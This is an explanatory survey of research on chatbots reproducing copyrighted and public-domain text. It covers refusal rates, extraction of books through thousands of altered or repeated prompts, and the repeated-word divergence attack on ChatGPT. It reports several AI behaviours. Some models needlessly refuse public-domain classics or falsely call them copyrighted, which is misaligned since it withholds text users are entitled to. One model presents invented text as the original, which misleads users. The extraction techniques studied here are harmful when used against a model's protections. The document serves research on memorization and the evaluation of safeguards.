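Newer reports focus more on this balance. OpenAI plotted GPT-6 Astra's safe handling of harmful requests against its helpfulness on legitimate ones, and found that it improved on its predecessors in both. The company ran its main safety tests without the surrounding safeguards, so the scores reflect the model itself. Anthropic reported very low rates of needless refusal for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias.

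None of those results concerns copyrighted or public-domain text. The Astra card opens with seven points that OpenAI considers the most important facts about the launch's safety, and none of them is about memorized text either. Most concern hacking, misaligned behavior and resistance to manipulation, where the potential harm is much greater. A model could do very well on all of these tests and still give out a recent novel or refuse to quote Dickens.

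### Two kinds of error

A refusal policy can fail by letting protected text through or by withholding text the user was entitled to. A model makes the second error when it refuses to provide a public-domain poem, a summary, or a sentence quoted to make a point. Short quotations are the hardest of these to judge. European law allows quotation to illustrate an argument or compare ideas, but the quoted words must be part of a new text, and putting quotation marks around a copied page isn't enough.

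A refusal rate combines these errors with cases where the model couldn't have reproduced the text anyway. The invented counts below are for three chatbots, each given 100 requests for copyrighted passages and 100 for public-domain passages. The third column shows what would happen on the copyrighted requests if the chatbots never refused.

| Chatbot | Copyrighted: refused | Copyrighted: copied | Copied with refusals off | Public domain: refused |
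|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 60 | 85 |
| B | 90 | 1 | 60 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A and B refuse equally often, but A copies ten times as often as B because all of its few answers are copies, while most of B's are summaries. A also refuses nearly every request for a classic. C refuses only 10 requests but copies no more than B does. It has memorized very little, so most of its answers are summaries or invented text.

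The protection from refusals is the third column minus the second, which is 50 passages for A, 59 for B and only one for C. Outside researchers can rarely get the third column's figure for a commercial chatbot because they can't turn off its refusals. But they can also ask for public-domain books and see how much the model reproduces when it has less reason to refuse.

### A test with 40 books

Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs and Memorization*, used this approach on seven chat models that were available in January 2024 and are now outdated. They chose 20 popular books still under copyright and 20 in the public domain, and sent about 29 requests per book. Most requests asked plainly for a chapter, a scene or the continuation of a quotation, but eight of the 29 templates used simple tricks, so the results don't come purely from plain requests.

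The researchers counted a match as significant if it was longer than 160 characters, a little under 30 words. They borrowed this limit from a German law on user-generated content, which presumes, under certain conditions, that shorter excerpts are lawful. However, European copyright law in general has no minimum length, so even a short extract can be protected. The researchers allowed isolated one-word differences within a match, such as British and American spellings, which raised the number of matches by about half.

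They then sorted at least 260 answers for each model and type of book by hand. In the table, "copied" means the answer contained a significant match. The rest were mostly summaries, shorter matches or invented passages.

| Model | Copyrighted: refused | Copyrighted: copied | Public domain: refused | Public domain: copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.6% | 7.3% | 19.0% | 59.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.0% | 1.2% | 91.1% | 4.7% |
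| Llama 2 70B | 44.1% | 8.8% | 11.5% | 17.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 8.3% | 0% | 19.8% |
| Luminous 70B | 35.7% | 0% | 32.8% | 1.6% |
| Alpaca 7B | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 4.5% |
| OpenGPT-X 7B | 4.4% | 0% | 4.5% | 0% |

GPT-4 comes closest to what a developer would want. It copied from most of the classics requested but from few of the protected books. Part of that gap must come from memorization, since passages from famous old books appear more often in training data. But GPT-4 also refused 74% of the requests for protected books, usually citing copyright, and those refusals very likely contributed to the gap.

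GPT-3.5 copied even less, but by refusing almost everything. Alpaca never refused, yet it copied from protected books in only 0.5% of its answers. About 62% of its answers on those books were invented text presented as the original, which avoids copying but misleads the user.

Mueller and colleagues also divided the amount of text each model copied from protected books by the amount it copied from public-domain ones. A low ratio should mean that the model treats the two kinds of book differently. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both had a ratio of 0.023, although GPT-4 reproduced about 12 times as much of each kind. Alpaca had a ratio of 0.022 without refusing anything, probably because it had memorized little beyond the most popular classics. The ratio is therefore useful only when read together with the refusals and the total amount copied.

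The strongest evidence that refusals work comes from comparing versions of the same product. Between the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-4, the text copied from copyrighted books fell by 77%, from 3,324 characters per book to 775. Copying from public-domain books rose by 42%, so the newer version had become more selective rather than simply worse at reciting.

The change was probably due to training. In the June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, answers often broke off after a few copied words, which suggests an output filter. By November these cutoffs had nearly disappeared, and many answers cited copyright when refusing. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed, so this is an inference. The change in GPT-3.5 over the same months was less selective, with copying down 98% for protected books but also 89% for public-domain ones.

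Some of GPT-4's refusals were also wrong or ineffective. It sometimes gave the correct publication date of an old book and then claimed that the book was under copyright. In a smaller set of answers that the researchers examined more closely, about 3% contained a refusal followed by a significant amount of the copied text.

### Books, songs and poems

*SHIELD* tested eight models from the same period on shorter, simpler requests. The researchers asked for the openings of 50 copyrighted bestsellers and the lyrics of 100 of the most-streamed songs on Spotify. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I apologize," a method that would miss the contradictory answers just described. They also recorded the longest run of words copied from the original, which makes the refusal rates much easier to interpret.

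GPT-4o refused 98% of the plain requests for books and all of those for lyrics. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, refused every request of both kinds. The longest runs they copied averaged only about two words, no more than a summary of the book might share with it by chance.

A model's refusal rate doesn't by itself show how much text it will reproduce. Two other models refused none of the requests for books, but only one posed a real risk of reproducing them. Mistral 7B's longest reproduced run averaged 2.5 words and never exceeded five, and the researchers conclude that it probably hadn't memorized the books. The longest run from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged about 10 words and reached 65 in one case.

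The study also included 100 books and 100 well-known poems in the public domain. For these, the researchers averaged the results of plain requests with those of prompts that gave only the opening of a work. Claude 3 Haiku refused 75% of the time for the books and 81% for the poems. In one answer, it declined to give the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, published in 1859, on the mistaken grounds that the text was copyrighted. It also refused 75% of the time for copyrighted books, averaged the same way, so its refusals had no visible connection to a book's copyright status.

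Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the reverse pattern, refusing 17% of requests for public-domain books and none for copyrighted ones. GPT-4o refused no more than 2% of requests for the classics and poems, and its longest copied run from the old books averaged 58.5 words. Like GPT-4 in the study by Mueller and colleagues, it could evidently recite at length but declined plain requests for copyrighted books. GPT-4o also refused 80% of plain requests for 20 books whose copyright had expired in some countries but not in others. The correct response for those books depends on the user's location, which the model may not have.

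A model that refuses all of n independent requests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Claude 3 Haiku refused all 50 requests for books and all 100 for songs, so its failure rate could be up to roughly 6% for books and 3% for songs. OpenAI reported "near or at 100%" for o1, but the same limit can't be calculated without the number of prompts. These limits apply only to requests like those tested, and both studies used famous works, which a model is most likely to recognize as protected. Mueller and colleagues always asked for as much text as possible, so their results don't show how often models decline requests for a one-sentence quotation.

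GPT-3.5 Turbo's results varied widely. In *SHIELD*, it refused 95% of requests for lyrics but only 18% of requests for copyrighted books, and one answer copied 114 words in a row from a book. OpenAI may have given it far more training examples about songs than about novels. But in the test by Mueller and colleagues, GPT-3.5 refused 96% of requests for copyrighted books. The two studies worded their requests differently and may have used different versions of the model.

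## How much does the wording of a request matter?

A user can ask for a text directly, supply its opening and ask the model to continue, reword the request, repeat it, or split it into parts. A model that has learned from refusal training to decline one kind of request may respond differently to another.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study of four commercial models. Two refused the first request but answered an altered version of it, and the other two did not refuse the first request. The models' later output ranged from nearly all of a book to no copied passages.

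### One short opening

Ahmed and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They chose 13 books, 11 of them still under copyright in the United States. Most were books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily in the earlier study of open models, so the tests were more likely to succeed on this sample than on books in general.

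The researchers gave the model the opening words of each book, usually part of the first sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the book's next words, they kept asking for more until the model refused or signaled the end of the book, or until they reached a fixed limit on requests. When a model refused the first request, they sent up to 10,000 altered versions of it.

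The researchers supplied no text from the book except the short opening, and the model had to continue from its own output for hundreds of requests. A long correct stretch is therefore strong evidence that the text was in its weights. In the tests on base models, by contrast, each 50-token passage came with its own genuine opening.

As a negative control, the researchers used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. No model got past the first step with it, or with *The Duchess War*, an older novel from the main sample. The control shows that the models couldn't continue an unfamiliar opening, but it didn't test the long series of requests that followed for other books.

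### What counted as copied

A model that knows a story well can write a scene with the right characters and events in new words. To exclude such scenes, Ahmed and colleagues used a program that finds runs of identical words appearing in the same order in the book and in the model's output. The program joins runs that only a few differing words separate, and then discards every block with fewer than 100 matching words. What remains gives the score:

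share copied = matching words in the remaining blocks / words in the whole book

A matching passage must be at least 100 words long to count, well over twice the usual minimum of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. For example, when given the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene in which a tall, gaunt shadow comes out of the trees. The book has the same scene and some of the same phrases, but the matching passages are far too short to count.

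The score tends to be too low. One block from *Frankenstein* spans 150 words of the novel, but only the 141 words that match exactly count toward the total. The program can also miss copied text that appears out of order.

### Four results for one book

All four models reproduced thousands of words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table includes only the cost of the requests to continue, because the altered first requests were very cheap.

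| Model | First request | Altered attempts | Share copied | Longest block | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | refused | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | answered | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | answered | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | refused | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These are the paper's headline figures. Its detailed results give slightly lower shares for the same runs, from 92.3% for Claude to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

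Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 didn't refuse the researchers' requests, although a Google filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted some early Gemini runs. Their results can't show what difference wording makes. The models might have refused a request for "chapter one", which the researchers didn't try, or they might have had little training to refuse requests for books. The second explanation would fit the 2024 results in *SHIELD*, where Gemini 1.5 Pro refused none of the requests for copyrighted books.

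Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did have working refusals. Once an altered request got past Claude's refusals, the model produced nearly the whole novel. GPT-4.1 produced about 3,200 words and then refused to go beyond the end of the first chapter.

GPT-4.1's low score reflects the point at which it began refusing again, so it is weak evidence of how much of the book the model had memorized. In a follow-up, Ahmed and colleagues restarted at each chapter by giving the model that chapter's first sentence, and they retried after refusals. They recovered more text this way, but the additional first sentences also gave the model more help.

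The researchers warn against reading the results as a ranking of the models, because they adjusted the setup for each one and mainly reported the run that yielded the most text. They also never tried altered requests on Gemini or Grok, and doing so might have changed those models' scores. The study shows that each model could reproduce long passages under some conditions, but a fair comparison would need the same conditions for all of them and many more runs.

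### Most books gave much less

The Harry Potter results are far from typical. Of the 45 runs in the paper's detailed results, 34 recovered 10% or less of the book. Eight of the 11 higher results came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two from Grok 3 and one from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Comparing one model's results on different books avoids most of the problems of comparing models. The table shows Claude's results for the other 11 books whose text it began to continue. *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* are in the public domain.

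| Book | Altered attempts | Share copied |
|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 6 | 97.5% |
| *1984* | 6 | 95.5% |
| *Frankenstein* | 43 | 94.3% |
| *The Hobbit* | 23 | 70.2% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 6 | 35.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 23 | 32.6% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 6 | 10.1% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 6 | 5.6% |
| *Beloved* | 6 | 2.0% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 2,143 | 0.8% |
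| *Catch-22* | 23 | 0.1% |

Claude stopped refusing after six attempts for both *1984* and *Beloved*, but it then reproduced 95.5% of *1984* and 2.0% of *Beloved*. Changing the request determined whether Claude would answer, but it couldn't make the model reproduce a book it hadn't memorized well enough to continue.

For *Beloved*, Claude wrote about 102,000 words, slightly more than the novel contains, and fewer than 2,000 of them counted as copied. Ahmed and colleagues looked at samples of the text that didn't count as copied, from all the models, and often found the original's character names, plot elements and themes. They didn't measure how common this was. Copyright can cover more than exact wording, so some of that text could still matter legally.

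A low score also doesn't prove that a model has memorized little. Once its output departs from the book, each new request builds on the wrong text. The earlier tests of Llama 3.1 70B could extract far more of *Beloved* when they supplied a longer opening from the book itself. Tests that start only at the beginning of a book would miss passages that a model has memorized from the middle.

A book's length also affects its score. Claude's run on *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* reached the request limit after Claude had written about 97,000 words. The book has 198,000, so even perfect copying would have scored only 49%. About 73% of what Claude wrote matched the novel. A small percentage of a long book can also be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700 words.

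### Why repetition weakens a refusal

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. A refusal that almost always works can therefore fail against someone who keeps trying. If each try has probability p of succeeding, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in n tries is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

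The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that the refusal holds for all n tries. If it holds 99.9% of the time, p is 0.001, and the probability that it holds for 1,000 tries in a row is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The probability that at least one try succeeds is therefore about 63%.

| How often the refusal holds | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
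| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.999% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a model's refusals fail a tenth as often, a persistent user needs about ten times as many tries to get past them. This helps when tries are slow or expensive, but software can send thousands of short requests cheaply.

Small tests can miss the problem. Some models scored perfectly on plain requests in 2024, but their refusals might still fail under heavy repetition.

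The same arithmetic applies to memorized text when no refusal is involved. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues used a model's token probabilities to calculate how often it should produce each of 250 Wikipedia passages from its training data. They then generated 1,000 outputs per passage, and the observed rates matched the calculated ones.

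Hayes and colleagues also point out that succeeding after many attempts can do as much harm as succeeding early. Someone looking for a phone or credit card number can often check which of several answers is right, so the wrong answers hardly hinder them.

Repeating a request is much more effective against a chatbot's refusals than against weak memorization. A user can get a passage only if the model answers and has memorized the text. Suppose it answers one request in 1,000. If each answer has a 60% chance of containing the passage, as in the earlier worked example, 1,000 tries have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. If each answer has only a 0.1% chance of containing the passage, 1,000 tries have about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once.

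### Are the tries really independent?

The formula can mislead when the tries depend on each other. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of the time on average because one wording in 1,000 always gets an answer and the rest always get a refusal. Someone who picks one wording at random has a 0.1% chance of getting an answer, however many times they send it, while someone who tries 1,000 different wordings chosen at random has a 63% chance of finding one that works.

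The book study shows signs of both patterns. Claude stopped refusing on the sixth attempt for six of the 12 books and on the 23rd for three others, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The researchers generated their alterations in a repeatable way, so the same few altered requests probably worked for many books. But Ahmed and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 could refuse a request and later grant the identical one. They didn't measure how much of their overall success came from altering requests and how much from sending so many.

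The number of attempts needed with GPT-4.1 ranged from five for *The Great Gatsby* to 9,949 for *The Hunger Games*. Copyright status does not seem to fully explain the difference, because *Frankenstein*, which is in the public domain like *The Great Gatsby*, and *The Hobbit*, which is under copyright, both took 24. No altered request produced a close enough continuation of *The Da Vinci Code* or *Catch-22*, which are also under copyright.

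A single success also shows only roughly how reliable a refusal was. If the 5,179 attempts on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* had been independent and equally likely to work, the best estimate of the success rate would be about one in 5,200, but any rate between roughly one in 1,400 and one in 200,000 would be compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level.

Repeated requests can also help the developer, because copying a whole book takes hundreds of them and a model that checks each one has hundreds of chances to stop. Claude's run on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* involved 480 requests to continue. If the model had had an independent 1% chance of refusing each one, the run would have had less than a 1% chance of finishing.

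Claude received 6,170 requests to continue across the 12 books in the reported runs and refused none, though the researchers had adjusted their setup after meeting refusals in early trials. This resembles the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues found in older models, where most of the protection lay in the first few words of an answer. In a long conversation, the pages of the novel that the model has already produced may have a similar effect to the opening of a harmful answer. Ahmed and colleagues didn't test that explanation. GPT-4.1, however, eventually refused in every run, so a model that has started to recite can still stop.

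### Instructions that reveal more than the original opening

Changing a request can get past a refusal, as in the examples so far, but it can also affect how closely an answer follows the original text. In *Alpaca against Vicuna*, Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024) studied this with models that are now outdated, including several chat models built on the first version of Llama. They used one model to reword instructions repeatedly and kept the versions that brought another model's answers closest to a passage from its training data.

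On average, prompting with the reworded instructions produced 23.7% more overlap than prompting with the passage's own opening, an increase of about five percentage points. The largest gains were around 12 points. For code from GitHub, one chat model's overlap rose from 24.7% to about 36%.

When Kassem and colleagues supplied only the original opening, chat models seemed to reveal less training text than base models did. With reworded instructions, the chat models revealed more. A chat model is trained to follow instructions, so a test designed for base models can make it look safer than it is. Kassem and colleagues caution that their results don't mean chat models regurgitate more in general or are more vulnerable.

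In a test on 300 passages from the Harry Potter books, GPT-4 refused 13.65% of the time when given the original opening of a passage, and GPT-4o refused 26.19% of the time. Neither model refused any of the reworded instructions. With no refusals in 300 tries, the true refusal rate for such instructions was probably below about 1%. The models had apparently learned to refuse some requests to continue a passage, but not instructions that asked for similar content in another form.

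An answer to a reworded instruction isn't necessarily a copy, though. The overlap score in this study counts words that appear in the same order in both texts, even with other words between them. For example, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog sat near the mat" share four of six words in order, an overlap of 67%, but the longest copied run is two words. GPT-4o's average overlap of 25% for books and news articles can therefore arise without any long copied passage.

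The instructions may also have contained part of the answer, because by default the researchers wrote them with access to the whole target passage. They penalized instructions that shared too much wording with the passage, and they got similar results in some tests when they used only its opening. But a paraphrase can still reveal names, events and their order.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, illustrates the problem with an invented example. A prompt mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh at night, and the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh." If the book contains the same eight words, a matching program will report a copy, even though the prompt supplied most of them. Cooper, who co-led the book study, is criticizing a different paper, but the criticism applies to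 any prompt built from the text it is meant to extract.

Kassem and colleagues ran a check that suggests how large the effect could be. Their method scored 23.3 on books from the training data and 16.7 on books that weren't in it. If the two sets of books were otherwise similar, about 70% of the score required no memorization. The remaining 6.6 points are evidence that reworded instructions bring out some memorized text, but much less than the raw score implies.

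The same caution applies to their test of a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model's output overlapped with the books by 10.2% when the prompt was the original opening and by 23.6% when the instructions were reworded. The model had probably not forgotten everything, but the higher figure is not far above the overlap the method produced for books outside the training data.

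Feedback between attempts can also raise overlap. *RECAP* (Duarte, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a system in which a second model compares each attempt with the original passage and identifies the differences. Across more than 30 books, the system raised GPT-4.1's average overlap on copyrighted text from 0.38 to 0.47, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. These figures use the looser kind of score, so they aren't directly comparable with the 4.0% that GPT-4.1 reached on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Some of the improvement could come from hints in the feedback, which is based on the original text.

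Prompts that contain a book's content are useful for auditing a model, since the auditor already has the book. They are weaker evidence that a user without the text could obtain it. The design that uses one short opening is much closer to that user's situation, and its 100-word minimum makes it implausible that the matches are coincidental.

### Cost, disclosure and newer models

Cooper argues that studies of commercial models should report their costs, because the price helps determine whether extraction is a practical threat. In the book study, continuing a book with Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cost more than $100. The most expensive run cost about $189 and recovered only 2% of *Beloved*. Shops sell the novel for a few dollars, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that there are easier ways to pirate a book.

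However, the cost was not always high enough to deter extraction. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about three-quarters of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* for $2.44, and most of its other runs cost less than 50 cents. The price depended on each company's rates and the length of the conversation, and had no clear connection to how well the model protected the text.

In an early trial on the ChatGPT website, the researchers obtained the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they couldn't reliably get through the API. The novel is in the public domain, so there was no copyright reason for a refusal. But the result suggests that API tests can underestimate what ordinary users could get from the website.

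Ahmed and colleagues notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. All except xAI acknowledged the report. By November 29, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat app. When the waiting period ended on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems, though Ahmed and colleagues don't name them.

No test of this kind appears to have been published for models released in 2026. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a March 2026 study of book copying, used the older models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Newer models may refuse more consistently. OpenAI reports a 99.99% success rate for GPT-6 Astra against users who try to override its instructions, which suggests this, but the test didn't measure requests for memorized books. Even a refusal that held 99.99% of the time would have a 63% chance of failing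 at least once in 10,000 independent tries.

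## Can memorized text come out when nobody asked for it?

Refusal training helps only when the input looks like a request the model was trained to decline. Some inputs contain no request for protected text but are so odd that the model stops behaving like an assistant and outputs training data. A model can also copy training data during an ordinary task, such as writing a tutorial for a user who isn't trying to copy anything.

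### A chatbot that passed the usual test

On July 11, 2023, Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind was working on an unrelated paper when ChatGPT responded to a repetitive prompt with strange, disconnected text. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the research team's plain-language account, nobody understood why until July 31. The team then found long stretches of the output in The Pile, a public collection of training text.

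This was surprising because ChatGPT had seemed unusually safe. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used a standard test in which they prompted a model with random fragments of Wikipedia and measured how much of its output belonged to copied runs of at least 50 tokens. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the now outdated chat model they tested, scored 0.02%. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a sister model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation, scored 0.85%, about 40 times as much.

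Either the chat model had memorized very little or its later training was keeping memorized text out of its output. The results from the repetitive input supported the second explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction several hundred times and then drifted into unrelated text, which the researchers call divergence. Most of that text was nonsense, but some was copied from the web. Copied text made up about 3% of the output, 150 times the rate in the standard test and more than three times the rate for the sister model.

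Nasr and colleagues then took 1,000 of the longest memorized passages that the chat model had produced and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while the sister model completed 75%. Someone relying on this test would have wrongly concluded that the chat model had memorized almost none of these passages.

### What the researchers recovered

OpenAI hasn't released GPT-3.5's training data, so the researchers merged four public training collections into nine terabytes of text as a substitute and searched it for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose that length after checking for accidental overlaps between the collections and news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

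A match shows that a passage was already on the web, which does not quite prove that OpenAI trained on it. But passages this long are unlikely to match by coincidence, and the output also included random strings such as a bitcoin address. The method is more likely to miss copied text than to overcount it. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 pieces of output, they found 150 nearly word for word, while their own collection contained only 70.

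The team recovered more than 10,000 different passages with $200 of queries. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the later conference version, reports 27,171 for the same $200. The longest passage was over 4,000 characters from a website's terms of service. Others included complete poems, paragraphs from novels, computer code and explicit material.

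The researchers also estimated that they could recover about a gigabyte with a larger budget. That figure is much less certain, because it assumes the chat model would keep producing new passages at the same pace as GPT-Neo, a smaller open model.

In the 2023 version, 16.9% of the 15,000 outputs tested contained memorized personal information, including phone numbers, addresses, social media handles and birthdays. The researchers checked suspected details against their web collection and confirmed them in 85.8% of the outputs that seemed to contain such information. The 2025 version counts only phone numbers and email addresses, which automated tools found in 1,455 of 15,309 outputs, or 9.5%. These percentages cover only outputs produced after the model had diverged, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user would see someone's phone number.

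### OpenAI blocks the method

The team sent OpenAI a draft on August 30, 2023, and published on November 28, after the customary 90 days. 404 Media reported OpenAI's response in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words Forever Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. The method no longer worked by the time of the 2025 paper.

Blocking this input was fairly easy, since a developer can train the model to refuse it or use a filter to reject it. In their plain-language account, the researchers compare this to patching one exploit without fixing the vulnerability. The model would still contain the memorized text, and some other input might make it diverge. They also point out that ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users at the time, and apparently none of them had noticed that it was reciting training data. A few people had independently found the strange behavior in August but didn't realize where the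 text came from.

The same method was much less productive on other models. It did not work on GPT-4. All 12 open models in the 2025 study diverged, some of them often, but they almost never landed on memorized text. For Llama 65B, this happened in less than 0.14% of cases. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but copied text made up only 0.35% of what followed and came from just 23 documents. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore seems to have been an extreme case. (A second method in the 2025 paper, fine-tuning, also worked on GPT-4.)

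Two later studies tried other ways to extract training text. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) found repetition unreliable and instead further trained aligned Llama models, which had produced few exact matches under an earlier method. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that open models can recite examples from the later stages of their training, often with small changes that an exact comparison would miss.

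### Why repetition might have this effect

Nasr and colleagues offered several explanations, which they labeled speculation. One is that OpenAI may have trained the model on the same data many times, which would increase memorization. In a check on other models, those trained on their data more times revealed more of it. But this would explain only why the model had memorized so much text, not why repeating a word brought it out.

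Another explanation comes from how developers prepare training text, joining many documents with a special marker between them. During pretraining, a model learns to disregard everything before the marker, because the next document usually has nothing to do with the last one. If a long repetition has a similar effect inside the model, it may disregard the conversation and start writing a new document, as a base model would. The researchers found some support for this in Llama 7B, where the internal signals for a repeated token became increasingly similar to those for the marker at the start of a text. However, that model produced no training data when it diverged.

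In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this effect to specific parts of several open models. To predict the next token, a model gives each earlier token a weight, called attention. Most of these models give the first token an unusually large weight, which seems to help them write fluently.

To do this, the model has to detect which token comes first. In Llama 2, the first layer mostly gives weight to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can only attend to itself, which produces a distinct signal. A long run of identical tokens produces almost the same signal, because there is little else to attend to. One or two components in an early layer then amplify the signal, and the model processes each repeated token as if it were the start of a text.

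Yona and colleagues tested this by switching off those components in versions of Llama 1, 2 and 3 and Mistral, which reduced the abnormal signals in all four. A narrower fix, which held a component at its normal level, stopped the divergence in their examples and changed scores on general benchmarks by less than two percentage points. They also found that some inputs without exact repetition set off the same signals, so a filter that looks only for repeated words would miss those inputs.

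This is good evidence about why models lose track of the task. It doesn't explain why some of them then recite training data, which the paper says "remains unclear." Its example from a model with public training data is a loose rephrasing of a web page, which would fail the 50-token test. The researchers also couldn't examine the internals of GPT-3.5 Turbo because its weights are private.

### What base models write without a prompt

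If repetition does make a model start a new document, it matters what models write when they start from nothing. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured this in three base models whose complete training data is public, so they could check every output against the data itself instead of a sample of the web. The table shows how often an output contained a copied run of at least 50 tokens, with ranges covering four combinations of model and training collection.

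| What the model received | Outputs with a long copied run |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| A sentence similar to the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| The opening of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |
| No text at all | 1.9% to 41.4% |

Without a prompt, the models often copied at least as much as they did when given the opening of a real document. The 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 had the highest figure. The lowest figure is for English text copied by a model that mostly wrote Danish without a prompt. A long copied run of Danish appeared in 11% of that model's outputs.

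Most of this text was fairly harmless, such as software licenses, coding exercises and standard notices from old newspapers, which appear in many copies. But duplication didn't explain all of it. For one model, Comma, 6.6% of outputs without a prompt contained a long run of text that occurs only once in its training data, compared with 5.1% of outputs when the prompt was the opening of a document.

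The models also often copied text other than the document whose opening they were given. When prompted with a real opening, they reproduced the document's next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs, so most of the long copied runs came from elsewhere in the training data. A test that checks only for the expected continuation would miss them.

These results fit the idea that a chatbot recites more once it stops responding to the conversation. They do not test it directly, because Barmina and colleagues studied only base models. The researchers also warn against applying their figures to chatbots. Later training could make copying more or less likely.

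### Copying during ordinary tasks

Most people give chatbots normal tasks, and everyday sentences produced the fewest long copies in the base models. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) studied such tasks with 11 chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models all date from 2024, so the results are historical, but the study is unusually broad.

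The researchers wrote or collected 3,696 prompts for 15 tasks, including short stories, travel blogs, letters of recommendation, film reviews, tutorials and encyclopedia articles. None of the prompts was designed to extract training data. The researchers removed refusals from the results, such as a model declining to write a book review because of copyright. A model could refuse a harmless request like this and still copy someone's text during another task.

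They compared the answers with about ten terabytes of web text and calculated an overlap rate:

overlap rate = characters in matching runs of at least 50 characters / all characters in the answer

For example, if a 2,000-character answer contains one matching run of 60 characters and another of 90, its overlap rate is 7.5%. The researchers discounted words that the model could have copied from the prompt. They may have missed some copied text, because their web collection ended in March 2022 and the models had trained on newer material.

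Average overlap ranged from about 7% for the Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Explanatory writing had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%. Half of the short stories had no matching run. Rates were similar in two collections of real conversations with older models.

Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of answers contained a matching run of 100 characters, and about one in 10,000 contained a run of 1,000. In one of the worst cases, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. Claude 3 Haiku included 1,024 characters of existing code in a tutorial on setting up a web server. Six of the nine longest copies the researchers examined contained code, although they had not set any programming tasks.

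### Common phrases or memorized text?

An average overlap of 7% to 15% doesn't mean that the models memorized that share of their answers. Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, far less than the usual 50-token minimum, and two people can easily write the same eight words without copying. One match was the stock phrase "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Another, part of a sentence about the frequency of microwaves, appeared on only a handful of web pages and is much more likely to come from memory.

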